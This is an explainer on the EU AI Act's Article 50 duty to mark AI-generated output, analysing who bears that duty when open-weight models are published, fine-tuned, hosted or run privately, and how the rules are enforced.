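Marking by model developers can save money for everyone who builds on their models. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues recommended that companies, including small ones, use models that already mark their output to "minimise cost". If a model doesn't mark its output, each app company has to find and test its own method. Making upstream marking voluntary therefore spared model developers a cost but may have left more work for app companies, many of which are small.

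The final Code reduces that work in several ways, including lighter paperwork for open-source tools. Providers with fewer than one million monthly users may also charge for very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run, but authorities, journalists, researchers and civil society groups still get free access.

WITNESS's proposal would have shifted some of the burden back to the original model developers, but also some to fine-tuners. Many fine-tuners are hobbyists or small teams, so a binding duty would have to distinguish between a company's product and an individual's experiment.

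### Models and systems

The strongest objection to Measure 1.3 was legal. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the first draft imposed model-level obligations on signatories, although the Act's obligations apply to systems. Another law firm's note, JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, observed that the draft covered open-weight models despite certain exemptions for them in the Act. This point is weaker because the Act's open-source exemption does not extend to Article 50.

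WITNESS conceded in January that models were out of scope. It suggested addressing the measures to system providers and describing marks in the model as "enabling conditions", design features that let others comply later. It argued that the Act's recitals support this because they present providers' measures as a way to make transparency possible downstream.

This would have worked for a company that releases a model and also runs its own service, but not for a laboratory that only uploads weights, because such a laboratory is not a system provider. Yet a mark in the weights matters most in that case. By April, WITNESS considered Measure 1.3 within scope but left the legal argument to others.

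The final text limits the Code's mandatory measures to what the law requires, although a voluntary code could in theory go further. It does this by defining "will" as what a signatory must do to comply with Article 50. In its July Guidelines, the Commission also took the view that a model released on its own falls outside the marking duty. The Commission has to review the Code at least every two years, and WITNESS wants the next version to make marking mandatory for open-weight developers. On the Commission's reading, that would probably require amending the Act.

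## Who must mark the output of a modified open model, July to December 2026

Under the Commission's July 2026 Guidelines on Article 50, a company that fine-tunes an open model and sells it as an app must mark the output, but the laboratory that published the weights does not have to. It is less clear who must do so when somebody publishes weights together with code, and in some situations nobody has to mark the output.

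The text of the Guidelines is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The cover document, the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 22 translations, but gives no adoption date. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

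### Models, components and systems

An open-source licence does not exempt the provider of an AI system from marking its output. But the European Commission exempts the makers of free and open-source components, including models, if the components do not constitute an AI system "in part or in whole". It still encourages them to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible.

The words "in part" are confusing. Any model becomes part of a system once somebody builds on it, so a literal reading would cover every released model. The Commission probably did not mean this, because it also places general-purpose models and other generative models outside Article 50. It may have meant releases that include a working system alongside other material, such as a repository with weights, training data and a finished chat program.

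The exemption for components applies only to free and open-source ones, but the passage on models has no licence condition. A laboratory that publishes weights under a more restrictive licence is therefore in the same position as one that publishes them under a free and open-source licence.

Marking could become more than a recommendation for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers have a legal duty to reduce that risk, and the Commission says that one measure may be marking at the model level, where appropriate.

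### Six common cases

The table applies the Guidelines and the Act's definitions to six situations. "Label" means the visible notice on deepfakes and some published text.

| Case | Who must mark | Who must label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A laboratory publishes weights alone | Whoever later offers a system built on them | Professional users of that system |
| A laboratory publishes weights with a ready-to-run application | The laboratory | Professional users of the application |
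| A start-up fine-tunes an open model and sells an app | The start-up | Professional users of the app |
| A hobbyist uploads fine-tuned weights to a model hub | Whoever later offers a system built on them | Professional users of that system |
| A person makes deepfakes at home and posts them | The app's provider, if the person used an app; otherwise probably nobody | Nobody under the AI Act |
| A firm uses an open system unchanged | The system's provider | The firm |

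### When weights and code become a system

The Commission gives no test for when weights and code together count as a system. Its closest guidance is an example of a typical provider, whose customers can use the application directly "without the need for modifications or additional components". This description would fit a desktop program that comes with its model and opens a prompt window, but not weights alone.

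Many releases are somewhere in between. The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion included a sample script that turned a typed command into a picture, which programmers could use as it was but most people could not. The Act's recitals mention a user interface as an example of what a model lacks, and it is debatable whether a command line counts as one.

Developers also publish weights in standard formats that other people's software can load. One party has then released a model and another a component, and the only person with a complete system may be the user who combines them. The Guidelines do not discuss this arrangement, which gives laboratories a reason to release weights without the application that would make them providers.

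A laboratory that publishes a system must provide both the marks and a way to detect them. It is responsible for the system as it placed it on the market. On that wording, the laboratory is not in breach if a user later deletes the marking code.

How well the mark must resist deletion is less clear. The European Commission's definition of robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks, but only as far as technically feasible. Providers do not have to use experimental research, and watermarks stored in weights are probably still experimental. A laboratory could therefore argue that ordinary marking code is enough, but an authority might reply that such a mark is not robust because anyone can switch it off.

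The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption would be hard to claim for a model that anyone may download and use for any purpose.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The start-up in the third case is a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, because it offers a system under its own name. The European Commission also treats a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies somebody else's finished system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The first provider remains responsible for the original. The Commission sets no minimum size for the modification, so light fine-tuning appears to be enough.

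The start-up may rely on a mark that the model's developer built in, but it must show that the result complies. Ordinary fine-tuning can erase a watermark stored in the weights, so the start-up would have to retest the mark after its own training, which would require access to the developer's detector. Adding a watermark after generation, on its own servers, would usually be simpler.

A small budget is only a limited excuse for a provider, because the Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective question that does not depend on the provider's resources. The cost of a method counts separately.

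The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models contain a different test. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few fine-tuners use close to that much.

Crossing that threshold brings duties for models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, but not a duty to mark output, because Article 50(2) applies to systems. A laboratory that retrains a model using half the original computing power and uploads only the weights therefore has no marking duty, while a start-up that fine-tunes a model in an afternoon and sells an app built on it must mark the app's output.

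However, the threshold could change who supervises the start-up. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive competence over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A start-up that becomes the provider of its modified model might therefore be supervised by the AI Office instead of its national authority. This is uncertain because the relevant article does not mention modified models.

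### Hobbyists and model hubs

A hobbyist who uploads only fine-tuned weights has released a model and has no marking duty, even if the fine-tuning erased the original developer's watermark. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the hobbyist also publishes a small app that runs the model.

Under the amended AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), someone can become a provider by placing a system on the market or by putting it into service. Placing on the market requires a commercial activity, which a hobby usually is not. The definition of putting into service does not have this condition and covers supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer", so a hobbyist whose app goes first to a business might count as a provider.

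The exemption for personal activity would not help a hobbyist developer, because it covers only deployers' duties. The Guidelines give no example of such a developer.

A hub that hosts someone else's complete system may be a distributor under the Act, but the marking duty applies only to providers. The hub might become a provider if it supplies the interface and computing power itself, as Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested for some pages on Hugging Face.

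California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. If they license a system to others, the contract must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add a hidden disclosure. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. AB 853, enacted in October 2025, moved the start of the law to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also bars sites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering generative systems that do not add the disclosure. The bill that GitHub and the Software Freedom Conservancy argued over in June 2026 would change the licensing rules.

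### Private and professional users

The exemption for personal use would not cover a person who runs a profitable deepfake channel. It also exempts only the user. In the European Commission's example, someone who uses an AI system to make deepfakes for a family Christmas card does not have to label them, but the system's provider still has to mark them.

Someone who makes the same card with downloaded weights and separate software may have no provider to rely on to mark the picture. In that case, the picture can lawfully go without a mark or a label. One could argue from the text that this person is a provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. But a provider must also act under their own name or trademark, which hardly describes someone generating pictures at home.

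A social media platform that only spreads the picture is not a deployer either. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but an unmarked picture has no mark to preserve. Broadcasters that show a private person's deepfake may have to label it under other laws or professional rules.

The Act has a stricter rule for sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

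That ban deals with circumvention more directly than Article 50 does. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards should take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". If people get around the safeguards, the corrections expected of a provider depend partly on how it released the system, for example, as open source. Article 50(2) contains no similar guidance on how far a provider has to anticipate the removal of marks.

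The ban on using such systems is addressed to deployers, so it probably does not reach someone acting privately, although criminal law may.

The firm in the sixth case is a deployer. It has to label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. It does not have to add machine-readable marks if it uses a complete system as supplied. If it downloads only weights and builds its own internal tool, it becomes a provider, because the definition of a provider includes organisations that develop a system and put it into service for their own use.

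A firm that only switches off the marking step is harder to classify. It has modified the system, but the modifier in the Commission's example also puts the system into service under its own name. A firm that does not do this could argue that it is still only a deployer. If that argument succeeded, nobody would be responsible for the missing mark, because the original provider would have complied with its duty for the version it released.

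### Enforcement and the transition

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, national authorities and the AI Office enforce the obligations, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so when EU institutions are the providers or deployers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

Some national authorities are very new. Poland's office, the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU, began work on 28 October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and impose fines.

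The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. Authorities may reduce a fine if the company has implemented the Code's commitments.

When an open-weight laboratory offers an app built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and order the app's withdrawal from the market. If a national authority suspects a breach by such a laboratory, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Withdrawing a downloadable system would stop new official downloads, but existing copies would still work.

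Foreign developers have the same duties if they offer a system in the EU. The European Commission says that the Act can also apply to those who do not, if people use their system's output there. However, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own. A developer who offers a complete system for download worldwide would have difficulty arguing that European use was unforeseeable, but a fine could be hard to collect from a small developer with no assets in Europe.

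The grace period that ended on 2 December covered only systems on the market before 2 August. A start-up that fine-tuned an older system and launched it under its own name in September probably did not qualify, because under the Commission's interpretation the start-up was the provider of a new system.

The provider of an older downloadable application can add marking to the official version but can't update copies that people have already saved. Content generated before 2 August does not need marking retroactively. 凤凰网科技 reported that common EU technical standards for marking, and detailed rules for detection across different systems, were still in preparation when the grace period ended.

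### Which open-weight developers signed the Code

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Cohere, Aleph Alpha, the image company Bria.ai and the voice company Resemble.ai, as well as Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance, Stability AI and Hugging Face were not among the provider section's signatories when it had 95, and the list has since grown slightly. Stability AI's absence matters because it was one of the two main suppliers of models to other companies' image apps in the survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

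Signing the Code changes little for open-weight releases, because the Code encourages but does not require model-level watermarks. Meta or Mistral can therefore comply with the Code and still publish weights that produce unmarked output.

A Chinese laboratory that offers its own chatbot in the EU has to mark the output whether or not it signs the Code. If it only publishes weights, it has no marking duty either way.

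The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, in which signatories to the code would share good practice and work on improving the technology. Developers who have signed the code could use the task forces to agree on how to mark the output of open models, although the Commission did not mention open models in its description of the task forces.
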